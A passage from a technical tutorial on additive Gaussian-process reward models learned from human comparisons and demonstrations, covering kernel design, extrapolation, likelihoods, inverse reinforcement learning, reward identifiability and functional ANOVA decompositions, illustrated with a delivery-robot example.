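Under the Bradley–Terry model, a component's variance can be translated into choice rates. If the variance is 4, the difference between the component's values at two well-separated inputs is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$. At a difference of 2.8, people choose the better option 94% of the time. A designer who expects one feature to sway people only slightly should start with a much smaller variance.

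The initial influence of each order depends on its number of terms as well as its variance. If every base kernel is scaled to equal 1 when two outcomes are identical, then with ten features the first order contributes $10\sigma_1^2$ to the prior variance and the second contributes $45\sigma_2^2$, because there are 45 pairs. Setting $\sigma_1 = \sigma_2$ therefore gives the pairs 82% of the total. For the two orders to start with equal influence, $\sigma_1^2$ has to be 4.5 times $\sigma_2^2$.

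Using one variance per order also gives all 45 pairs the same variance. The designer can instead give every term its own variance, which raises the number from 2 to 55. Smoothing-spline ANOVA, an older statistical method that builds similar sums from splines, weights every term separately and in practice usually includes no interactions beyond pairs.

An intermediate option is to multiply each base kernel by its own variance $v_d$. The Newton–Girard recursion still works, because it accepts any base values. For a first-order kernel, Binois and Wycoff note that this roughly doubles the number of parameters to estimate. With pairs included, the variance of a pair becomes $\sigma_2^2 v_i v_j$, so two features with large individual effects automatically get a large interaction. That may be undesirable for the delivery robot, since speed and load could both matter a lot without interacting.

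For an audit, writing out the terms is usually simplest. The robot's designer could keep all ten first-order terms, add one pairwise term for speed and crowding with its own variance, and leave out the other 44 pairs. The designer then doesn't need the recursion, and the reader gets ten shape plots and one two-way chart.

A shorter formula includes every order at once:

$$\prod_{d=1}^{D} (1 + \alpha z_d) = 1 + \alpha e_1 + \alpha^2 e_2 + \dots + \alpha^D e_D.$$

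This is $E(\alpha)$, and it takes only $D$ steps to compute. For the base values above and $\alpha = 1$, it gives 1.9 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 3.42, which equals 1 + 1.6 + 0.73 + 0.09. But a single number now fixes the weight of every order. Suppose a designer with ten features wants the pairs to have as much total variance as the single features. That requires $\alpha = 10/45 \approx 0.22$, which gives the 120 triples 59% as much total variance as the pairs. The designer can't remove the triples without changing the balance between the first two orders.

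Another option, which Tony Plate proposed in 1999 to trade readability against flexibility, is to keep only the first and top orders. The reward is then a readable sum of single-feature functions plus one joint function of all the features. If the fitted joint function is nearly flat, the shape plots show almost all of the reward. If it is large, the plots miss a large part of the reward, and the reader can't tell which features are responsible. Duvenaud and colleagues object that intermediate orders often contribute most of the variance. Their evidence is the fitted order variances, which are open to dispute because a product of base kernels can also represent functions of a single feature.

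### Extrapolation

Under a first-order kernel, two outcomes that share one feature value stay correlated however much their other features differ. This explains the L-shaped experiment, in which an additive GP predicted a peak far from its training data. The peak lay outside both arms of the L, but each of its coordinates occurred in one of the arms. With length scales of 1, the Gaussian kernel gives a test point at (3, 3) and a training point at (3, 0) a covariance of $\exp(-4.5) = 0.011$ out of a possible 1, so the training point provides almost no information about the test point. The first-order kernel gives them a covariance of 1.011 out of a possible 2.

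The first-order kernel's advantage over the Gaussian kernel grows with the number of features. Binois and Wycoff note that the squared distance between two random points in a $d$-dimensional unit cube averages $d/6$. With length scales of 0.5, two points at that distance have a Gaussian covariance of 0.036 for ten features and 0.00005 for thirty. The first-order covariance between random points averages 76% of its maximum for any number of features.

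Durrande, Ginsbourger and Roustant (2011), in *Additive Covariance Kernels for High-Dimensional Gaussian Process Modeling*, compared additive and product kernels on random functions with half their variance from a first-order sum and half from a product kernel, using ten observations per feature. As the number of features grew, the share of variance that the product kernel could explain soon fell to almost nothing, while the additive kernel continued to capture the additive half. So even when a function isn't purely additive, the additive part may be the only part that a small dataset can determine.

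However, the L-shaped data could not show that the function was still additive at the peak. Duvenaud and colleagues used a kernel that allowed interactions, and it correctly attributed most of the variance to first-order terms. But if the true function had also had a bump in the empty corner, the training points and the prediction would have been the same. The extrapolation worked because the researchers had generated the data from an additive function.

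The delivery robot shows how badly this can go. Suppose people score every trip in its table except the fast one in a clear corridor, whose true score is 4. With a prior mean of zero and base kernels that are 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the GP makes these predictions for the missing trip:

| Kernel | Prediction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1 z_2$ (joint only) | 0 | 1 |
| $z_1 + z_2$ (first-order) | 0 | 0 |
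| $z_1 + z_2 + z_1 z_2$ | 0.29 | 1.46 |

The joint kernel predicts 0, the prior mean, because the observed scores give it no information about this trip. The first-order kernel also predicts 0, but by applying the 2-point penalty for speed from the crowded corridor, and its prediction has zero variance. Durrande and colleagues prove that, for additive kernels in general, observing three corners of a rectangle determines the fourth with zero variance. If people score all four trips, the first-order kernel matrix has no inverse, because one row is a linear combination of the other three.

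Adding observation noise makes the matrix invertible but does little to reduce the overconfidence. With a noise variance of 0.1, the first-order prediction becomes 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.51, and the true score is still nearly eight standard deviations away. A narrow error band on a shape plot therefore means that the data determine the component well if the reward is a sum, but it is not evidence that the reward is a sum.

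This affects data collection because some preference learners choose their next question where the model is most uncertain. With a first-order model, they would never ask about the fast trip in the clear corridor. Including the pair term restores the uncertainty, so the term can be worth keeping during data collection even if the designer hopes to drop it later. Without it, the designer has to add some questions that the model's uncertainty wouldn't select, such as the interaction contrasts in the previous section.

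### The same sum from splines, trees and networks

GPs are one of several ways to build the components. The classic GAM uses smoothing splines, which join cubic curves end to end. Explainable boosting machines use boosted decision trees, and neural additive models train a small network for each feature. All three can produce the same first-order sum as a GP, and a reader inspects them through the same shape plots. The spline GAM is especially close to a GP, because a smoothing spline is the average prediction of a GP with a particular kernel. Durrande and colleagues chose a Matérn kernel to match the smoothness of cubic splines, and their additive GP and the spline GAM performed similarly on their test function.

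The differences matter most where data run out. Suppose people have only judged trips with up to 4 metres of clearance, where the clearance component has reached 1 and is rising by half a point per metre. The versions disagree about a trip with 10 metres:

| Version | Within the data | Beyond the data | Value at 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP, squared-exponential, $\ell = 1$ m | Smooth curve | Returns to the prior mean | 0 |
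| Cubic smoothing spline | Smooth curve | Continues in a straight line | 4 |
| Boosted trees | Steps | Stays flat | 1 |
| Network with ReLU units | Joined straight segments | Eventually a straight line | Depends on the last segment |

An agent that maximises the reward will act on these values even though nobody supplied them. The spline rewards the robot for moving away from people indefinitely. The GP gives a higher reward at about 4 or 5 metres than at 10, which might look like a real preference on the shape plot. The GP's error band widens there, so a reader can see the uncertainty, but an agent that maximises the average prediction doesn't take the band into account. Trees and networks have no error band unless the designer adds one, for example by refitting the model to resampled data.

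Trees produce step functions, so they can represent a hard speed limit exactly, whereas a smooth kernel would round it off. But the reward is flat between steps, so a planner that follows the reward's slope gets no guidance there, and a tiny change in clearance at a step can reverse the robot's choice.

The designer can remove much of the disagreement about the tails by capping the feature. If the reward uses the smaller of the clearance and 4 metres, every version gives a trip with 10 metres of clearance the same score as one with 4. Capping is still an assumption about what people want, but anyone reading the feature's definition can see it. Adding a linear kernel to the GP makes the opposite assumption, that the trend continues.

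## Fitting the reward to comparisons and demonstrations

The kernel determines which rewards are plausible before any data arrive. To learn from data, the designer also needs a likelihood, which gives the probability of each answer or action under a given reward.

### Two models of how people answer

Imagine that a person comparing two trips adds random noise to the reward of each and picks the one with the higher total. As Benavoli and Azzimonti explain, Gumbel noise (a skewed bell curve) leads to the Bradley–Terry model, and Gaussian noise leads to the probit model:

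$$P_{\text{BT}}(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}, \qquad P_{\text{probit}}(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{R(A) - R(B)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each option. Doubling both the rewards and $\sigma$ leaves every probability unchanged, so comparisons can determine rewards only relative to the noise. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, fix the scale by setting $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ to 1.

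The Bradley–Terry and probit models differ mainly in how they treat surprising answers. Suppose the designer scales the probit model so that both give an 88% chance of choosing the better option when the rewards differ by 2. When the rewards differ by 6, people pick the worse option about once in 400 answers under Bradley–Terry, but only once in 5,000 under probit. A careless answer to an easy question therefore distorts a probit fit more.

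### Why the posterior needs an approximation

When people give numerical scores with Gaussian noise, a GP prior leads to a GP posterior with an exact formula. After a comparison such as "slow is better", the posterior has no such formula, because the comparison makes one side of the bell curve less likely without ruling it out, which skews the distribution.

Suppose the prior for slow minus fast in the crowded corridor has mean 0 and variance 2, and $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma = 1$. After one person chooses "slow", the exact posterior has mean 0.92 and standard deviation 1.07, but its peak is at 0.77. A normal distribution peaks at its mean, so the exact posterior is not normal even after a single answer.

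The Laplace approximation finds the posterior's peak and fits a Gaussian to the curvature there, which gives a mean of 0.77 and a standard deviation of 1.03. Expectation propagation approximates the effect of each answer with a Gaussian factor, then adjusts the factors in turn until they are consistent with one another. With one answer, it matches the exact mean and standard deviation. Bıyık and colleagues describe it as more accurate than Laplace but slower. Variational methods search for the Gaussian with the smallest divergence from the exact posterior. The usual divergence heavily penalises placing probability where the posterior has almost none, so the Gaussian and the error bands on the shape plots tend to be too narrow.

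Designers can also avoid the approximation. Benavoli and Azzimonti report that the exact probit posterior is a skew Gaussian process, and that an efficient procedure can sample from it. But the errors in this example are small compared with those from a wrong kernel.

### The kernel on reward differences

Both likelihoods depend only on the difference $g(u, v) = R(u) - R(v)$. This is a linear function of $R$, so a GP on $R$ gives a GP on $g$. Expanding the covariance gives its kernel:

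$$\begin{aligned}
k_{\text{pref}}\big((u,v),(u',v')\big) &= \mathrm{Cov}\big(R(u) - R(v),\; R(u') - R(v')\big)\\
&= k(u,u') + k(v,v') - k(u,v') - k(v,u').
\end{aligned}$$

Houlsby and colleagues used this kernel to turn preference learning into ordinary GP classification, where each input is a pair of options and the label is which one was preferred. Swapping the two options reverses the sign of $g$, so the probabilities of preferring each one always add up to 1.

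Under a first-order kernel, $k_{\text{pref}}$ is a sum of one such expression per feature. If both options in a pair have the same value of a feature, the four terms for that feature cancel. So when the robot's designer asks about fast and slow trips in the same corridor, only the speed kernel $k_s$ remains. Let

$$B = k_s(\text{fast},\text{fast}) + k_s(\text{slow},\text{slow}) - 2k_s(\text{fast},\text{slow}).$$

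The difference has variance $B$ in both the clear corridor and the crowded one, and the covariance between the two differences is also $B$, so their correlation is 1.

Under a product kernel $k_s k_c$, where $k_c$ compares corridors and equals 1 for identical ones, each variance is still $B$. The covariance is now $B\,k_c(\text{clear},\text{crowded})$, because every term compares trips in different corridors. The correlation therefore equals the base kernel between clear and crowded. If the kernel has a speed term with variance $v_1$ and a pair term with variance $v_{12}$, the correlation is

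$$\frac{v_1 + v_{12}\,k_c(\text{clear},\text{crowded})}{v_1 + v_{12}}.$$

The table shows how one answer of "slow" in the crowded corridor affects each model. The base kernels are 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ is 1.

| Kernel | Correlation | Fast minus slow, crowded | Fast minus slow, clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1 + z_2$ (first-order) | 1 | −0.92 ± 1.07 | −0.92 ± 1.07 |
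| $z_1 + z_2 + z_1 z_2$ | 0.5 | −1.43 ± 1.40 | −0.71 ± 1.87 |
| $z_1 z_2$ (joint only) | 0 | −0.92 ± 1.07 | 0 ± 1.41 |

The first-order model treats the answer as if the person had also given it in the clear corridor. If the reward is a sum, this greatly reduces the data needed. Suppose there are ten kinds of corridor, the designer collects 50 answers in each, and 12% of the answers in each are "fast". Estimating the log-odds separately for each corridor gives a standard error of 0.44. The first-order model pools all 500 answers and gets 0.14. It would need only 50 answers in total to get 0.44.

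The same pooling makes the model confident when it is wrong. After 50 answers from the crowded corridor alone, the model estimates the log-odds of choosing "fast" in the clear corridor at about −2, with a standard error of 0.44. The true value is +2, about nine standard errors away.

Collecting answers in both corridors doesn't fix this. If 44 of 50 people choose "fast" when the corridor is clear and 6 of 50 when it is crowded, the first-order model pools these into 50 out of 100 and estimates the effect of speed as 0, with a standard error of 0.2. People care a great deal about speed, in opposite directions in the two corridors, but the shape plot for speed is flat with a narrow error band, so a reader would conclude that they don't care. The shape plot alone can't reveal the problem, but separating the model's prediction errors by corridor would.

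### Gaussian process rewards on robots

Bıyık and colleagues tested GP rewards with simulated and real people. Their kernel is the Gaussian one, so their reward has no separate components. They adjust it so that the reward is always zero at one reference point $\bar{x}$:

$$k(x,x') = e^{-\theta\lVert x-x'\rVert^2} - e^{-\theta\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2 - \theta\lVert x'-\bar{x}\rVert^2}.$$

This removes an arbitrary constant that comparisons can't determine. They use the probit likelihood and the Laplace approximation.

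Their method also chooses which pair of trajectories to ask about, picking the one whose answer should provide the most information about the reward. It calculates this information as the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the reward were known. The subtraction removes uncertainty that comes from the person guessing, as when two trajectories are nearly equal. They prove that comparing a trajectory with itself provides the least information by this measure.

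With a first-order kernel, this rule would give the robot's two speed questions the same value, so the designer still has to add the interaction contrasts separately.

The simulations used a driving task with four features and a throwing task with two. Simulated people answered up to 200 questions according to a random linear or quadratic reward, with only five runs per setting. When the true reward was quadratic, the GP predicted answers better than a linear model, whose accuracy varied widely between runs. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the GP caught up. Choosing informative questions also worked better than choosing questions at random, though the researchers warn that random questions look just as good if the test set contains many uninteresting trajectories.

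In the human study, ten people taught a robot arm to play a version of mini-golf in which it could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. Everyone privately gave each of eight targets a score from 2 to 9. Each method learned from 15 comparisons per person. Five more random comparisons per person measured accuracy, and people then rated, on a nine-point scale, the best shot each method found.

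| Method | Accuracy | Rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|
| GP, informative questions | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| Linear reward, informative questions | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |
| GP, random questions | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |

The ranges are standard errors, and the GP with informative questions was significantly better on both measures (p < 0.05). With 50 test answers in total, the accuracy gap is 37 correct predictions against 31. The ratings are stronger evidence because they differ from the linear model's by several standard errors.

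The study doesn't show that the reward had to be a joint function of speed and angle. A linear reward is always highest at an extreme speed and angle, so it can't give the top score to a target in the middle. A first-order GP can, because its speed and angle components can each peak anywhere, though it can't represent every assignment of scores to eight targets. Without a first-order GP among the baselines, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from curved components and how much from interactions.

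Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, added a simulated swimming robot with ten features taken directly from its states and actions. When the true reward was linear, the GP was still behind the linear model after 200 questions, though it was improving. They attribute the gap to the number of features. An additive kernel should help most in this situation, but they compared joint kernels only with a linear reward. They also note that neural rewards typically need tens of thousands of comparisons, so a GP that performs poorly after 200 may still need fewer comparisons than a neural reward.

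### Newer methods for comparisons

Refitting a GP after every answer takes more and more computation as the data grow. Ryzhov (2026), in *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning*, instead replaces the posterior after each answer with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance, then uses that as the prior for the next answer. Each update has a closed form. If the person compares $z_1$ with $z_2$, the change in the estimated reward at any $x$ is proportional to $k(x, z_1) - k(x, z_2)$, where $k$ is the current covariance.

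With a first-order kernel, the designer can see which components each answer changes. If the first question compares trips that differ only in speed, the answer changes only the speed component. Once a question has compared trips that differ in both speed and crowding, the estimates of those two components depend on each other, so a later answer about speed alone can also change the crowding component.

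Approximating an approximation could let errors build up, and they tend to grow when the two options are far apart. Ryzhov's method therefore sometimes replaces the most informative pair with two options that are closer together on the line between them. He proves that, with this change, the gap between the best option and the chosen one shrinks to zero. For one Matérn kernel, the bound on this gap shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/4}$ after $n$ comparisons, compared with $n^{-3/8}$ for numerical scores. Halving the bound takes about 16 times as many comparisons, or about 6 times as many scores.

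Much recent work looks for the best option rather than learning the whole reward. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, derive an exact formula for a rule that chooses each question by looking one answer ahead, a calculation researchers had considered intractable for comparisons. The rule often beat existing ones on their benchmarks. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses comparisons to refine promising regions, because searching the whole space becomes inefficient when there are many features.

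These methods suit someone who needs one good exoskeleton setting, but an auditor also needs to know the reward for other settings. If the questions cluster around the best option, the shape plots remain uncertain everywhere else, and an agent in a new environment may end up in those uncertain regions. An additive kernel handles many features differently, by letting answers from one region inform a whole component.

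Chau, Gonzalez and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, question whether people's answers reflect a reward function. Someone may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no reward function can represent, additive or not. Their GP models each pairwise preference directly, so it allows such cycles. If this GP predicts new answers much better than a GP on rewards, adding interactions to the reward is unlikely to close the gap.

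### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration shows which action someone took, and the reason may lie many steps in the future. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, connect rewards to actions with the maximum entropy model, in which an expert usually takes the better action but sometimes makes mistakes, especially when little is at stake:

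$$P(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

Here $r(s)$ is the reward in state $s$, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. $Q(s,a)$ is roughly the total reward expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$. With two actions, the log-odds of choosing one over the other equal the difference in their $Q$ values, so each observed choice can be treated as a Bradley–Terry comparison between the futures that follow the two actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) similarly represents observed actions as preference graphs.

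Fitting the reward takes four steps:

1. Choose a small set of states as inducing points, and guess the reward at each one.
2. Use the GP's average prediction to fill in the reward everywhere else.
3. Solve the equations for $Q$ and $V$, and calculate the probability of the demonstrated actions.
4. Adjust the guesses and the kernel's parameters to increase that probability multiplied by the GP prior, then repeat.

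The search can get stuck at a poor solution, so Levine and colleagues restart it from several random points when they use a more complicated kernel.

Their standard kernel is again Gaussian, with a separate weight for each feature and a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. This selects features but doesn't separate their effects. The test tasks needed interactions between features anyway. In one, a grid contains coloured objects, and the reward is positive near both colour 1 and colour 2, negative near colour 1 alone, and zero elsewhere. If the positive and negative rewards are 1 and −1, being near colour 2 adds 2 to the reward when colour 1 is also nearby, and nothing otherwise. In the other, a car should drive as fast as possible, but near police it should not exceed twice the speed of traffic.

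On the grid, given 16 or more short demonstrations, the GP learned rewards that worked as well as the true one. On the highway with discrete features, it did only slightly better than earlier methods on the road where it had learned, but much better on new roads. The earlier methods had found rewards that explained the driving without using the right features. Levine and colleagues say they chose tasks that are hard for linear rewards, and would expect linear methods to do about as well if good features were available.

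*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) argues that complicated rewards require too many inducing points, and recommends neural networks instead. An additive reward would weaken this objection. With ten features at ten levels each, a first-order reward has 91 free values (a constant and nine per feature), compared with ten billion for an unrestricted reward. In principle, 91 well-placed inducing points are enough to determine the first-order reward.

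### Has anyone used an explicitly additive kernel?

No published method appears to learn a reward function with a GP kernel designed to be additive. The 2012 paper *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* learns from demonstrations that are only locally optimal, and lets the designer add linear features to a GP reward. The resulting reward is partly additive, with linear components plus one joint function of all the features.

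Work on utility functions comes closer. *Learning GAI-decomposable Utility Models for Multiattribute Decision Making* combines many kernels and keeps only a few components, which identifies the groups of features that interact. Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues combine GPs with robust ordinal regression, in which a conclusion is accepted only if it holds for every utility function consistent with the answers. They approximate the utility by a sum of terms, one for each chosen group of features. Benavoli and Azzimonti also cite spline-based additive choice models from 1999 and 2007. Chang and colleagues learned their additive reward from clinicians' records without a GP.

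There is no technical obstacle to closing this gap, since a designer could replace the Gaussian kernel in the method of Bıyık and colleagues with a first-order additive one and leave the likelihood, the Laplace approximation and the question-selection rule unchanged. But until someone publishes results from this change, the case for additive GP rewards rests on mathematics and on experiments that test its parts separately.

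### What the data leave open

Even unlimited data would leave some parts of the reward undetermined. The simplest is the overall constant, which is harmless if the reward scores whole trips and the robot has to make a trip, but matters if the reward accrues at each step and trips vary in length. Adding 1 point per step doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, but it rewards a robot for taking longer to arrive. The designer can remove this ambiguity by comparing clips of different lengths. Moving a constant from one component to another also leaves the sum unchanged, but it affects how people read the shape plots.

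A feature that never differs within a pair creates a larger gap. The answers to the robot's two speed questions show how much speed is worth in each corridor, but not whether people prefer clear corridors to crowded ones. Adding 10 points to both trips in the crowded corridor would leave every answer the same. This doesn't matter if the robot can't choose its corridor, but if it later plans its own route, those 10 points would send it into the crowd. A first-order GP at least shows the problem, because the crowding component stays at its prior with a wide error band. Asking some questions that compare trips in different corridors would fix it.

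Potential shaping is harder to detect. For a potential $\psi$, which is any bounded function of the state, it changes the reward at each step to

$$r'(s, s') = r(s) + \gamma\,\psi(s') - \psi(s).$$

Over a trajectory of $T$ steps, the potentials in the middle cancel, so the discounted total changes by only $\gamma^T\psi(s_T) - \psi(s_0)$. This change is the same for two clips of equal length with the same start and end, so comparing them can't reveal it, though comparing clips with different ends can. As $T$ grows, the end term vanishes and leaves only $-\psi(s_0)$, which is the same for every policy, so the optimal policy doesn't change.

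Demonstrations do not remove any of this freedom. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that under the maximum entropy model, the logarithm of the expert's own action probabilities is always a valid reward. If the expert drives slowly 90% of the time, a reward of ln 0.9 = −0.11 for "slow" and ln 0.1 = −2.30 for "fast" reproduces the behaviour perfectly but contains no information about why the expert drives slowly.

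Shaping can also turn an additive reward into a non-additive one. Let $x$ be 1 when the robot is fast and 0 when it is slow, and let $y$ be 1 when the corridor is clear and 0 when it is crowded. Suppose the true reward at each step is $2 - 2x$, so the robot should always go slowly. This is a first-order sum. Now add shaping with $\psi = -4xy$, a multiple of the product of the two features:

$$r' = 2 - 2x + 4xy - 4\gamma x'y'.$$

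The first three terms reproduce the delivery robot's original table, with 4 for a fast robot in a clear corridor. The last term penalizes the robot for entering that state, so the best policy is still to go slowly. A reader who looked only at the chart for current speed and crowding would expect the robot to go fast in empty corridors. Suppose the robot starts slow in a corridor that stays clear, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Under both rewards, staying slow earns a total of 20, and speeding up permanently earns 2.

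An additive prior excludes this potential, because the product of $x$ and $y$ is an interaction. However, it allows every potential that is itself a sum, such as $\psi = -4x$:

$$r' = 2 - 2x + 4x - 4\gamma x' = 2 + 2x - 3.6x'.$$

This is a first-order sum over current speed and next speed. Its best policy is again to go slowly, but the shape plot for current speed now slopes upwards. An auditor who read only that plot would wrongly report that the reward favours speed.

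All these rewards rank policies identically in the original environment, so the choice between them doesn't matter for comparing policies there. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* explains that the choice matters when the environment's dynamics or the discount factor change, or when someone wants to interpret the reward, as in an audit.

The same paper selects a single reward by fixing, in every state, the average reward over chosen actions. A common version sets the reward for doing nothing to zero. The reward for any other action then measures how much better it is to take that action once and do nothing afterwards than to do nothing throughout. This reward has a clear meaning, but it may not be additive even if the true reward is, because the value of doing nothing can depend on several features jointly.

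Restricting the reward to the current state preserves the additive form and rules out both potentials in the robot example, since each adds a term for the next state that depends on the robot's choice. The restriction can still leave the components for features the robot doesn't control undetermined. If the robot's actions don't affect how crowded the corridor is, any crowding component gives the same policy, so its demonstrations can't be used to tell which one is right.

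## Splitting the fitted reward into components with one meaning

Even a designer who knows the reward of every possible trip can split it into components in many ways. These three sums all reproduce the delivery robot's table:

| Version | Constant | Speed component | Crowding component | Joint component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −2 if fast | 0 | +4 if fast and clear |
| B | 2 | +2 if fast | 0 | −4 if fast and crowded |
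| C | 2 | 0 | +1 if clear, −1 if crowded | +1 if fast and clear or slow and crowded, −1 otherwise |

The robot would behave the same way under all three versions, because they give each trip the same score. But the shape plot for speed slopes downwards in version A and upwards in version B, and is flat in version C. Three people who each saw a different one of these plots would disagree about whether the reward favours speed.

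If every combination of feature values can occur, only constants can move between the components of a first-order reward without changing the total. For example, adding 5 to the speed component and subtracting 5 from the crowding component shifts the heights of both shape plots but not their slopes, and a reader only needs the slopes to compare trips. With a joint component of speed and crowding, the whole speed component can move into the joint one, because any function of speed is also a function of speed and crowding.

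This also makes fitting unstable. In *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited*, Lu, Boukouvalas and Hensman (2022) generated data from $x_1^2 - 2x_2 + \cos(3x_1)\sin(5x_2)$ and fitted the additive kernel of Duvenaud and colleagues nine times from different starting points. The fits reached three different settings of the kernel's parameters. In one, the joint component contained much of the curve in $x_1$ and the straight line in $x_2$, and the two single-feature plots had wide error bands. In another, the single-feature components contained part of the interaction.

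### Functional ANOVA and Sobol indices

To get a unique split, the designer can require every component to average to zero over each of its features. This needs a stated distribution of the features, which for now are independent. The result is the functional ANOVA (short for "analysis of variance"), which goes back to work by Wassily Hoeffding in 1948:

$$\begin{aligned}
f_\emptyset &= \mathbb{E}[R],\\
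f_i(x_i) &= \mathbb{E}[R \mid x_i] - f_\emptyset,\\
f_{ij}(x_i,x_j) &= \mathbb{E}[R \mid x_i,x_j] - f_i(x_i) - f_j(x_j) - f_\emptyset,
\end{aligned}$$

and so on for larger groups. Each line takes the average reward for given values of some features and subtracts the parts that smaller components already cover.

The zero averages also make the components uncorrelated. If two components use different sets of features, at least one of them has a feature that the other lacks. Averaging their product over that feature gives zero. The variances therefore add up:

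$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \sum_u \mathrm{Var}(f_u), \qquad S_u = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f_u)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}.$$

The share $S_u$ is the Sobol index of component $u$.

Suppose the robot's four kinds of trip are equally likely. The average reward is 2. Fast trips average (0 + 4)/2 = 2 and so do slow trips, so the speed component is zero. Clear corridors average 3 and crowded ones average 1, so the crowding component is +1 for clear corridors and −1 for crowded ones. Subtracting the average and the crowding component from the table leaves an interaction of +1 or −1 in each cell, which gives version C. The total variance is 2, and crowding and the interaction contribute 1 each. The Sobol index is therefore 50% for the interaction and 0 for speed.

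The flat shape plot for speed hides two opposite effects, as it does when a first-order model pools answers from both corridors. Here, though, a reader can see both effects in the interaction chart.

### Building the condition into the kernel

A Gaussian process can satisfy the zero-average condition from the start. *ANOVA kernels and RKHS of zero mean functions for model-based sensitivity analysis* (Durrande, 2011) constructs kernels whose functions average to zero. Lu and colleagues combined these with the additive kernel and called the result the orthogonal additive kernel.

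Take a GP $f$ for one feature, with mean zero and kernel $k$, and let $p$ be the feature's distribution. The average $S = \int f(x)\,p(x)\,dx$ is a weighted sum of jointly normal values, so $S$ and the values of $f$ are jointly normal too. The covariance of $S$ with $f(x)$ and the variance of $S$ are

$$m(x) = \int k(x,u)\,p(u)\,du, \qquad v = \iint k(u,u')\,p(u)\,p(u')\,du\,du'.$$

Now condition on $S = 0$. The standard formula for conditioning normal variables keeps the mean at zero and changes the kernel to

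$$\tilde{k}(x,x') = k(x,x') - \frac{m(x)\,m(x')}{v}.$$

Averaging $\tilde{k}(x,x')$ over $x'$ gives $m(x) - m(x)\,v/v = 0$. The average of a function drawn from the new process therefore has zero variance, so it is always zero. For a pair of features, the designer multiplies their two kernels, and the resulting component averages to zero over either feature. A separate constant kernel models the overall average.

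For the robot, let each base kernel be 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, with both values of each feature equally likely. Then $m = 0.5$ and $v = 0.5$, so $\tilde{k}$ is 0.5 for a match and −0.5 otherwise. The speed component's values for fast and slow have a correlation of −1, so one is always the negative of the other. The product kernel is 0.25 or −0.25, and every joint component drawn from it is a multiple of the one in version C. The ordinary kernel describes the four rewards with nine values (one constant, two for speed, two for crowding and four for their combinations), while the constrained kernel uses four.

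If the base kernel is squared-exponential and the feature is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\delta^2$, the integrals have a closed form:

$$\tilde{k}(x,x') = e^{-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}} - \frac{\ell\sqrt{\ell^2+2\delta^2}}{\ell^2+\delta^2}\; e^{-\frac{(x-\mu)^2+(x'-\mu)^2}{2(\ell^2+\delta^2)}}.$$

With $\ell = \delta = 1$, the prior variance drops from 1 to 0.13 at the mean and to 0.88 two standard deviations away. The covariance between these two points changes from 0.14 to −0.18, because a component that is high in the middle must be low elsewhere.

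Few real features are normally distributed, so Lu and colleagues first pass each continuous feature through a learned invertible function that makes its distribution roughly normal. Zhang and colleagues object that the GP's smoothness assumptions then apply to a heavily distorted feature, which makes the model's uncertainty estimates questionable. A designer can instead use the observed values as the distribution, which turns the integrals into weighted sums and works with any kernel. Lu and colleagues did this for one dataset where the learned function failed.

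The constraint is especially useful for comparisons, which never determine a component's constant. With the ordinary match kernel, the speed component's values for fast and slow each have prior variance 1. Comparisons inform the difference between these values but not their average, so the average keeps its prior variance of 0.5. The error band on the shape plot therefore never gets narrower than ±0.71, however many questions people answer. The constrained kernel fixes the average at zero, so its band can shrink towards zero.

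Reading off the components takes one more calculation. Let $X$ be the trips that people compared, $\hat{r}$ their estimated rewards and $K$ their kernel matrix. The estimate of component $u$ is

$$\hat{f}_u(x) = \tilde{k}_u(x,X)\,K^{-1}\hat{r},$$

where $\tilde{k}_u$ includes the variance for that component. Only the first factor differs between components, and the estimates add up to the full reward because the kernels add up to the full kernel. The constrained base values can be negative, however, so multiplying out brackets is no longer a way to avoid subtraction when computing the kernel.

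Some readers want a single number per feature for a particular trip. Shapley values provide one by dividing each interaction equally among its features, and *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) computes them efficiently for this kind of GP. A fast trip in a clear corridor scores 2 above average, with 0.5 attributed to speed and 1.5 to crowding. These numbers are easy to read but don't show the interaction separately, so they can't replace the chart.

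### The disagreement over pumadyn

Pumadyn is a dataset of 8,192 records from a simulated robot arm, with eight input features. When Duvenaud and colleagues fitted their additive kernel to it in 2011, the fit assigned 99.5% of the variance to the eighth-order term, which suggests a function with too many interacting inputs to plot. The orthogonal kernel of Lu and colleagues explained over 99% of the variance with three components: two features on their own and the interaction between them. Adding more components did not noticeably improve its predictions.

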